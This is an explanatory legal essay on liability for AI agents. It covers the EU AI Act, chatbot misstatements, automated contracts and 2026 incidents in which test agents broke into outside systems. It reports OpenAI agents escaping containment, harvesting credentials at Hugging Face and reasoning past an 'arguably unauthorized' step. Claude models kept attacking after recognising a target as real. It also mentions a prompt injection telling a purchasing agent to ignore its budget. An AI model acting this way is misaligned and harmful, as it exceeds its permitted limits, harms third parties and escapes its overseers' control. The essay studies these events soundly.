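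The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would presume that a system is intended for high-risk uses, and classify it as high-risk, if the company presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence in the terms of service that forbids using the system for hiring decisions would not be enough if the advertisements showed it sorting CVs.

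The rule closes a loophole, but it could put the full set of high-risk duties on an assistant that most customers use to book trips. Nannini and colleagues write that companies selling general agent platforms can either restrict what customers do, through contracts and technical limits, or design for the most strictly regulated use they can foresee. The guidelines are still a draft and would not bind the courts.

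If the company restricts its assistant properly and the hospital uses it to rank nurses anyway, Article 25 shifts responsibility to the hospital. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's word for a developer. The hospital would then have to prepare technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it didn't write. That may deter careful hospitals, but a busy manager who pastes CVs into a chat window probably won't know the rule exists.

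### Behavior that changes after the assessment

A conformity assessment describes a system at one moment. Suppose the screening agent remembers which candidates the recruiters choose, and they often choose graduates of two local colleges. Six months later, it hardly recommends anyone else. No engineer has changed its weights, and the system's behavior shifted too gradually for anyone to say which day it changed.

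The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues think that an agent choosing among tools that the company has documented and tested does not meet this definition. Retraining the weights on new data may meet it if the company had not planned and tested for that. Gradual, unplanned drift is the hardest case because EU guidance on modified products assumes separate events, such as a software update. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch with continuous change as the deepest tension in the framework.

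They conclude that if a company cannot trace how a high-risk agent's behavior drifts, it cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements, and so may not place it on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026 that this was already the law, but since the postponement, the relevant duties begin in December 2027 for hiring systems. Still, on their reading, the Act covers such agents and bars them from the market, contrary to the view that they fall outside it.

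To comply, a company would regularly save versions of the agent's tools, memory and permissions and compare the agent's behavior with the tested baseline. For example, it could run the same 500 invented applications through the screening agent every month. The agent can rank the same people differently by chance, so the company would have to decide how large a change matters. Nannini and colleagues concede that methods for measuring such changes are not yet mature.

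An assessment can mislead even without drift. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better there. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Testing it only in Anthropic's office would have given the wrong impression of how it would perform elsewhere.

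### Responsibility along a chain of suppliers

Several organizations may be involved in building and running the screening agent. One company trained the model, another built the hiring software, others run the databases and email services the agent uses, and the hospital deployed it. The Act gives separate duties to the model's developer, the hiring software's developer and the hospital as deployer. The hiring software's developer must obtain the model's documentation and account for the model's known weaknesses in its own risk management.

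This arrangement depends on information passing down the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing gaps in knowledge. The model's developer may know that the model sometimes ignores restrictions but not that anyone uses it for hiring, while the hospital knows its applicants but very little about the model. Supervision is similarly split between the AI Office, which is responsible for general-purpose models, and national authorities, which are responsible for many of the systems built on them.

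The division is less clear when a company changes the model. Under Commission guidance, the company takes over the duties of a model developer only if its additional training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much the training changes the model's behavior. A small amount of extra training could make a model much more likely to act without permission and still fall far below a third. Nannini and colleagues note that critics find the threshold both too broad and too narrow, and that a court could choose another test.

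### How far the Act reaches

Defenders of the Act can reply that it covers all these cases in principle, and Nannini and colleagues largely agree. Legislators chose a definition based on function so that they would not have to rewrite the law for every new design. Rules written only for "agents" would have encouraged companies to argue that their products were something else.

The reply is persuasive about the definitions, but it doesn't explain how a company can comply. The technical standards that should explain this were still drafts in early 2026, and the European standards bodies hoped to finish them by the end of that year. The reply also doesn't help with the coding assistant, which fits the definition even though most of the duties don't apply to it.

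Agents that have not yet reached customers pose a different problem. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that the AI Office, which has had enforcement powers over such models since 2 August, found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

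Lawyers quoted in press coverage doubt that the EU AI Act applies to testing, because the Act exempts research. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. The AI Office can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those powers make most sense for a model that is already on sale.

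The Commission told Soares that the duties for each of the most advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This reading fits the risk better, since an agent can break into a company's servers whether or not it is for sale. It is also consistent with the Commission's response to an earlier incident, in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required, which implies that at least the reporting duty covers a model under test. No court has yet ruled on the Commission's reading.

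## When an AI speaks or makes a deal for a company, is it the company's act?

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and supervise AI systems, but it doesn't settle whether a company has to honor a deal that its software made. When the hospital's coding assistant rents servers during a repair, the cloud company expects payment, but the hospital may reply that nobody there ordered anything. A similar dispute arises if the chatbot on the hospital's website quotes a patient the wrong price for a scan. In both cases, a court has to decide whether the order or quote counts as the hospital's own act.

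### A program as an instrument

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of agency law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. The term "person" covers companies and governments but not computer programs, which are instruments of whoever uses them. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares a program that makes deals to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

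This rule removes an excuse the hospital might otherwise have had. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm that an employee did on a "frolic", the legal term for a private errand unconnected with the job. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, writes that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic. Its user faces the same consequences as the user of any other machine that goes wrong, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw the malfunction.

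A contract requires an agreement, which raises a question when a program, unlike a fax machine, chooses what to order. Every American state except New York has addressed this by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person knew about it at the time. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent, and the official commentary calls it a tool. The drafters assumed that these programs would stay within preset instructions, though their commentary left courts free to adapt the definition if programs became autonomous.

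The UN's commission on international trade law adopted a similar rule in 2024. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with an official guide, prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. If the parties have not agreed on their own procedure, the law attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result is not enough to defeat attribution. (A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.)

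The hospital could rely on the words "for that purpose", since it used the assistant to repair a login page, not to rent servers. But the guide mostly weighs against the hospital. It says that the user need not have known about the individual operations that followed from a request, and that a court should consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The hospital deployed the assistant and controlled its settings, and it benefited, at least if the repair succeeded.

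The guide describes automated systems as tools without a will of their own, and it avoids the word "decision" so as not to suggest otherwise. It also separates attribution from liability. Once a court attributes the order to the hospital, other rules determine whether the hospital owes anything, and the hospital may still have a claim against the company that supplied the assistant.

### Chatbots that gave customers wrong answers

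Jake Moffatt had to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket and applied for the difference, but did not receive it.

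In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that suggestion remarkable and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to a page on its website with the correct information, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

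The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal therefore had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that could prove thorough testing might win a similar case, even though the chatbot's words would still count as its own. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

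In 2026, a German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, heard a more technical version of the defense. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers, and that the texts it drew on contained no such claim. The court held that the chatbot was a technical means under the clinic's control. As evidence, it noted that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers after a complaint by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist".

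DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the Canadian and German decisions suggest that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The Hamm court's evidence of control is weaker than it looks, because the clinic's ability to block a word after a complaint doesn't prove that it could have predicted the error. But that ability is good evidence that nobody else was in a better position to stop the error. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

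California has put part of this reasoning into a statute. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, including carelessness where the law requires it.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

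Attribution is harder when the outcome depends on what a company knew. In the leading case, Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the outside prices that its software relied on, and the exchange's list of offers nearly emptied. Without its usual data, B2C2's program fell back on its programmer's preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency), about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's platform automatically bought ether at that price for customers who had been trading with borrowed money.

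Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal reasoned that any relevant knowledge had to be the programmer's, because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing with the same input. They asked whether he had known, when he wrote the program or at any time before the trades, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the price he had set, and whether he had meant to profit from such a mistake. He had chosen the price as a precaution against missing data, and B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have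 asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and believed that such a trader would have recognized a serious error at once.

Suppose B2C2 had instead used an AI agent built on a language model and told it to get good prices. Nobody would have chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin. The engineers who trained the model would know nothing about these trades, and the employee who wrote the instruction would never have considered a broken exchange. Under the majority's test, both would be innocent, so B2C2 would keep a windfall that a human trader who noticed the error might have to return. This would be true even if the agent's log contained a line such as "the other side's price data appears to be broken, so sell now", because no programmer would have known about the error.

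A language model that always picks the most probable word is deterministic too, but no person wrote the rule that produced its offer, so determinism is not really the problem. Mance's test suits learned models better because a court doesn't have to find what anyone actually knew. But it would subject companies' deals to the judgment of a trader who has time to look at them, and automated trading is meant to do without that judgment.

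UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it. They left the rule out, so the question falls to judges. It is more pressing for wrongs that require intent, such as breaking into a computer.

### When the vendor is the agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. He received only rejections, one less than an hour after he applied in the middle of the night. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday answered that it was not an employer and merely supplied software.

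American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let Mobley's claims of unintentional discrimination proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of the traditional job of hiring, because its software recommended some applicants and rejected others. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants does not hand that job to the spreadsheet's maker.

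The agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can own property and pay damages, although PYMNTS describes the screening tool as the agent. The software's role matters because a vendor may share the employer's legal duties if its program does the selecting, but is a supplier if the program only applies the employer's criteria. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products in court as simple tools, even if their advertisements promise more.

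In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. But neither ruling found that the software discriminates or that Workday is the employers' agent.

### Carrier, publisher or speaker?

When an AI system makes a false statement about someone, it raises the question of whose words they are. *AI and Liability*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), starts from the old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company carries conversations and isn't liable for what callers say, while a newspaper chooses what to print and can be liable even for a quotation. A company that writes the words itself is the speaker and can't attribute them to anyone else.

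German law treats search engines as something between a carrier and a publisher, and requires them to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. Google relied on this rule when two publishing companies sued over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, produced a summary that began "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. The summary also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source the summary cited was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher.

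LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court, ruled on 28 May that the summaries were Google's own statements because they organized the material in their own way and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court also reasoned that the owners of those pages had never made the accusations, so if Google were only an intermediary, the publishers might have no one to hold responsible. Google could have compared each summary with its sources without contacting their authors, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

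Google replied that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges applied a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is responsible for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it. They issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google said it would appeal.

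In Georgia, by contrast, OpenAI won a libel case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it. The judge held that a reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss. The judge rejected the argument that it is negligent to offer a product that sometimes makes mistakes, since that would amount to strict liability.

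OpenAI did not win on the ground that the words were ChatGPT's rather than its own. The cases came out differently mainly because the claims and the readers differed. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding it at fault, while Walters sought libel damages, which require fault. The Georgia judge considered how one skeptical journalist would read the statement, while the Munich judges considered people who glance at the top of a results page.

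The Munich court also held that an AI-generated opinion deserves less protection than a human one, because it comes from an algorithm and doesn't express anyone's conviction. Google is therefore responsible for the summary as its speaker, but doesn't get the full protection speakers normally have. That seems defensible, since ordering Google to withdraw the summary doesn't stop anyone from expressing a belief, but an American court could well reject it under the First Amendment.

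Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result about the same feature. A perfume maker complained that AI Overviews listed cheaper imitations of its scents. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court did not consider the listings Google's own use of the trademarks, because the text largely followed the search results and linked each statement to one of them. Both rulings can stand because trademark law and the law on reputation apply different tests. Together they suggest that the more a company's system adds to its sources, the closer the company comes to being a speaker. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) goes further, concluding from several German cases that any company that offers a generative system to the public is now responsible for its output, but the Berlin ruling shows that this is too broad.

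Schneier estimates that Google's summaries could contain 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. The figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Schneier accepts that most errors are harmless, but even if only a tiny share were harmful, a company that counts as the speaker of every summary would be making many harmful statements.

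### When an agent exceeds its instructions

These courts asked who had deployed the system, who could change it and, in Munich, who would be responsible for its statements if the company were not. None of them had to decide what an AI is. This approach works well when a company tries to disown an ordinary statement on its website, but less well when an AI agent negotiates, because the law of agency has detailed rules about limits on authority and the law of instruments has almost none.

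Suppose the hospital tells an AI purchasing agent to buy surgical gloves for no more than $50,000, and the agent agrees to pay $80,000. If a human buyer had done this, the supplier could still enforce the deal by showing apparent authority, meaning that the hospital's conduct had led the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer could make the deal. In a 1917 example given by DeMott, Thomas Edison's record company sent a man to hire singers, with orders to make their fees depend on the proceeds of each recital. He promised them unconditional fees, and the company had to pay because such fees were normal in the trade.

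Apparent authority has limits. In another of DeMott's cases, a man with no position at a company used an email address it had given him to buy more than $115,000 worth of old railcars. His check bounced, and the seller could not make the company pay. The court observed that if a company email address were enough, a night watchman who had one could sign the same contracts as the president.

If the purchasing agent is software, the instrument rule doesn't require this inquiry. The hospital has agreed to pay $80,000, just as it would have if an employee had typed the wrong number. For an ordinary order, the result is usually the same as with a human buyer, since the supplier can't see the limit in either case. The two rules give different results when the deal is unusual. A supplier who received a ten-year order from a junior buyer ought to call a manager, but an AI agent has no rank that the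 supplier could use to judge when to call.

UNCITRAL's model law has an optional article for such cases. Under it, the supplier could not rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the hospital did not expect it. A supplier who tricked the agent with a message telling it to ignore its budget would probably lose the deal, while an honest supplier would keep it. If the supplier had also left the negotiation to an AI agent and nobody had read the messages, the court would face the same difficulty as in *Quoine*.

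The first condition may also become harder to meet as companies learn that AI agents sometimes exceed their limits, because a judge may then find that the hospital should have expected its agent to do so. The hospital could answer that it expected occasional mistakes but not a ten-year contract, and the official guide supports looking at the particular action. Some scholars would avoid these difficulties by letting courts apply the rules on authority to the AI itself.

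Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree on their own rule, for example that no order above $50,000 is binding until a named employee confirms it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated deals, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. Such terms don't help against a seller who hasn't signed them. When buying from such a seller, the hospital would do better to give the agent a payment card with a $50,000 limit.

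## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to?

A spending limit on a payment card won't stop a hospital's AI purchasing agent from breaking into a supplier's computers to look up the lowest price the supplier has ever accepted. A court can often hold the hospital to a contract without determining what anyone there intended, but the criminal law on hacking mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. In 2026, AI agents got into several organizations' systems although nobody had told them to, and it is still unclear whether the companies that ran them broke any law.

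### What the agents reached

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a piece of software in a sealed environment and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out onto the internet, looked for answers to the test on other companies' computers, and entered Hugging Face's systems.

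The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and collected passwords and keys to other internal systems, including the company's messaging platform. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened one of the lawsuits that followed. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

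Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test on 20 July and went public the next day. Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluation group METR, later told the Senate that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents in the test had taken part (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). They gained nothing by it. Most already had the hidden code, and although some had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it, OpenAI's version did not.

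OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the damage:

- In the most serious case, the model extracted passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
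- In another, malicious software that Claude had published stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it took there to get further in.
- In the remaining case, the model compromised one company's application, then stopped after its written reasoning had identified the target as real.

The earliest incidents dated from April. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

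OpenAI's agents had broken out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. Claude had not needed to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left it with internet access. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

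### Whose intention was it?

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its basic offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers and took information without the company's permission, but whether the access was intentional is a harder question.

If AI agents are tools, what matters is the intent of the people using them, just as it matters that a burglar who drills open a safe meant to open it. OpenAI's staff meant to run a hacking test, but as KQED points out, they had not told the models to break into another company's servers. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that makes prosecution harder still, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that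 made the access unauthorized. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until about a week later.

Suppose instead that liability depends on the agents' own conduct. The logs contain something that closely resembles intention. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, called this "arguably unauthorized", and then cited the goal as a reason to continue. But the CFAA punishes persons, and an AI agent is not one. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, but only because an employee is a person who can commit a crime.

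Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described this gap to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He testified that if the senators replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout any of the long reports on the incident, the report would read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

His substitution gives a less damning result for Anthropic. If a human tester broke into a real company because her employer had assured her that everything she could reach was a simulation, a prosecutor would struggle to show that she knew the access was unauthorized. Claude Opus 4.7 is the exception, because in all four of its runs the model's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and the attack continued. In two of those runs, the reasoning concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. A human defendant might raise the same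 defense.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement helps OpenAI's reputation more than its legal position, because the basic offense of unauthorized access does not require malice. A student who logs into a professor's account out of curiosity can be guilty of it.

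A company's instructions can supply the intention that a crime requires. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, distinguishes cases by what the user asked for. If a hospital manager orders the purchasing agent to break into the supplier's database, she commits the crime, using the agent as her instrument. If she tells it to find the supplier's lowest price by any means, a court may have to decide how predictable the break-in was. If she only asks it to get a quote, and nothing similar has happened before, it would be very hard to prove that she intended a crime.

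### Recklessness, knowledge and negligence

One part of the CFAA applies to someone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage there. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might fall under this provision by running a highly capable hacking model with the safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But the access must still be intentional, so the argument has the same problem when nobody intended the break-in.

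Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to do damage. The case shows that a person can commit the offense through software that runs without further direction. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI had set up its test to keep the agents out of them.

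Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company whose agents broke into a computer without being told to could say it did not know they might do so. After several incidents, in his view, the next one is at least "knowing".

This argument gets stronger with every incident, but it equates knowing about a risk with knowing about an event. A trucking company can know that some of its drivers will speed this year without knowing that a particular driver is speeding tonight. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts treat a defendant who deliberately avoids confirming an incriminating fact as knowing it. That could apply to a company that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning what its agents were doing. It fits less well if the company looked at the evidence and misjudged it.

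OpenAI seems to have done the latter. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents moving through OpenAI's network but decided the test did not need to stop. One team had already seen agents reach the internet in late May. OpenAI says the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. They cleaned up the affected software and the tests resumed.

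Those facts fit negligence much better than hacking, because a negligence claimant does not have to prove that OpenAI intended or knew about the break-in. Hugging Face could argue that a careful laboratory would have stopped the test after the June alert, or at least watched the agents closely enough to notice hundreds of them attacking another company. It would not need to explain how the model works internally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares the situation to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)).

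OpenAI could reply that no established standard of care exists for such tests, and that its rivals have the same problem. Anthropic's disclosure supports the second point. But a court can find a company negligent even if its competitors act the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A judge could decide that a careful laboratory would ordinarily take those precautions.

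A bigger obstacle is that a negligence claim needs a claimant who has suffered a kind of loss the law compensates. Many American courts do not award negligence damages for purely financial harm, and the cost of investigating a break-in might count as purely financial. Hugging Face is also not suing for now, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, although its CEO, Clément Delangue, wants Congress to change the law.

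### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-access law. The law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the complaint in detail.

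The words about causing access help LASST a good deal, because it has to argue only that OpenAI set the agents' acts in motion, not that the acts were OpenAI's own. LASST must still prove that OpenAI did so knowingly, and it alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The June alert is evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were misusing its own network, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew they would enter someone else's network, and they did not start on Hugging Face until 10 July.

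LASST also relies on AB 316, the California statute that bars defendants from arguing that an AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff "autonomously caused the harm". If the patient in the allergy case sued in California, neither the hospital nor the developer could escape liability by showing that the coding assistant had deleted the table on its own. She would still have to prove that the deletion caused her injury and, in a negligence claim, that the defendant had been careless.

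It is less clear how AB 316 applies when the claim itself requires proof of knowledge. OpenAI can argue that nobody there knew about the break-in, which is different from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously. LASST can reply that the two defenses are the same in effect, since the company didn't know because the agents acted on their own, and that AB 316 would be nearly useless against hacking if OpenAI could avoid it by rewording the defense. OpenAI's reading is closer to the words of the statute, and a legislature that wanted to remove the knowledge requirement from a computer-crime law would normally say so.

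LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court has accepted diverted staff time as an injury in some circumstances, but a judge may doubt that the agents caused this harm to LASST in the sense AB 316 requires. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

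LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. If OpenAI's agents unexpectedly broke into a computer again, OpenAI could argue that it had not violated the injunction.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a state act against a danger to the community. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). People at the company chose to run those tests, so the state has less need to show that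 anyone intended the attack.

The state must instead show a danger to the public at large, and a break-in at one company looks more like a private harm. Bonta answers that Hugging Face was one of 80 known incidents (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The parties also disagree about how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the state, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI wrote in August that its own security alert led to the discovery. The difference bears on how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents. No court has ruled on either suit's allegations.

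### When the customer agrees and the website does not

Intent is easier to establish in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because Perplexity meant its agent to access Amazon accounts. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Customers gave Comet the passwords to their Amazon accounts, and it logged in and bought things for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the agent. Amazon alleges that the visits continued, and it sued under the CFAA and the California computer-access law.

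The dispute is about authorization. Perplexity sensibly argues that people may choose how they use their own accounts. If a customer can ask her son to log in and order printer paper, it seems odd that asking a program to do the same would result in a federal offense. On this view, Comet is the customer's tool and the visit is hers. Amazon replies that the computers belong to Amazon, and that Perplexity, not the customer, built and operates the agent.

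The trial judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage. Alston & Bird report that the judge thought Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, because access to the password-protected parts of the site could be unauthorized once Amazon had revoked permission, even if the customer agreed to it.

The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where users had let a company into their accounts but Facebook had told it to stay out. The injunction against Perplexity was on hold in July 2026 while the same court considered an appeal.

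The ruling matters to the hospital even though its purchasing agent does not break into any computers. If a supplier bans AI agents from its ordering site and the hospital's agent keeps logging in with the hospital's own password, the supplier could accuse the hospital or the agent's maker of unauthorized access. A manager who ignored the ban could not easily claim the visits were unintentional. A broad win for Amazon would let large websites keep out agents that compete with their own, while a broad win for Perplexity would make it hard for sites to exclude agents that behave badly.

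### Ferguson and the language of tools

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, argued on 25 September 2026 that AI agents should be treated as tools. He objected to "anthropomorphizing" them because he thinks companies describe agents as if they were people to escape liability for results the companies caused. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*).

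Ferguson's example assumes that somebody gave the instruction, but nobody did in the Hugging Face case, which made the subject urgent. His position that AI is a tool can still hold. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day is liable if the fire reaches his neighbor's barn, even if he didn't mean it to. His carelessness is enough to make him pay for the barn, but not to convict him of burning it down on purpose. Similarly, treating an AI agent as a tool can make a careless user liable for a break-in, but carelessness does not establish the intent that the CFAA requires.

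The FTC usually does not have to prove intent to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In late September it confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that reportedly covers agents operating outside their test environments. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that consumers suffered a substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid, and Hugging Face's own losses may not qualify. Deception could be easier to prove if a company had promised the public stricter controls than it used.

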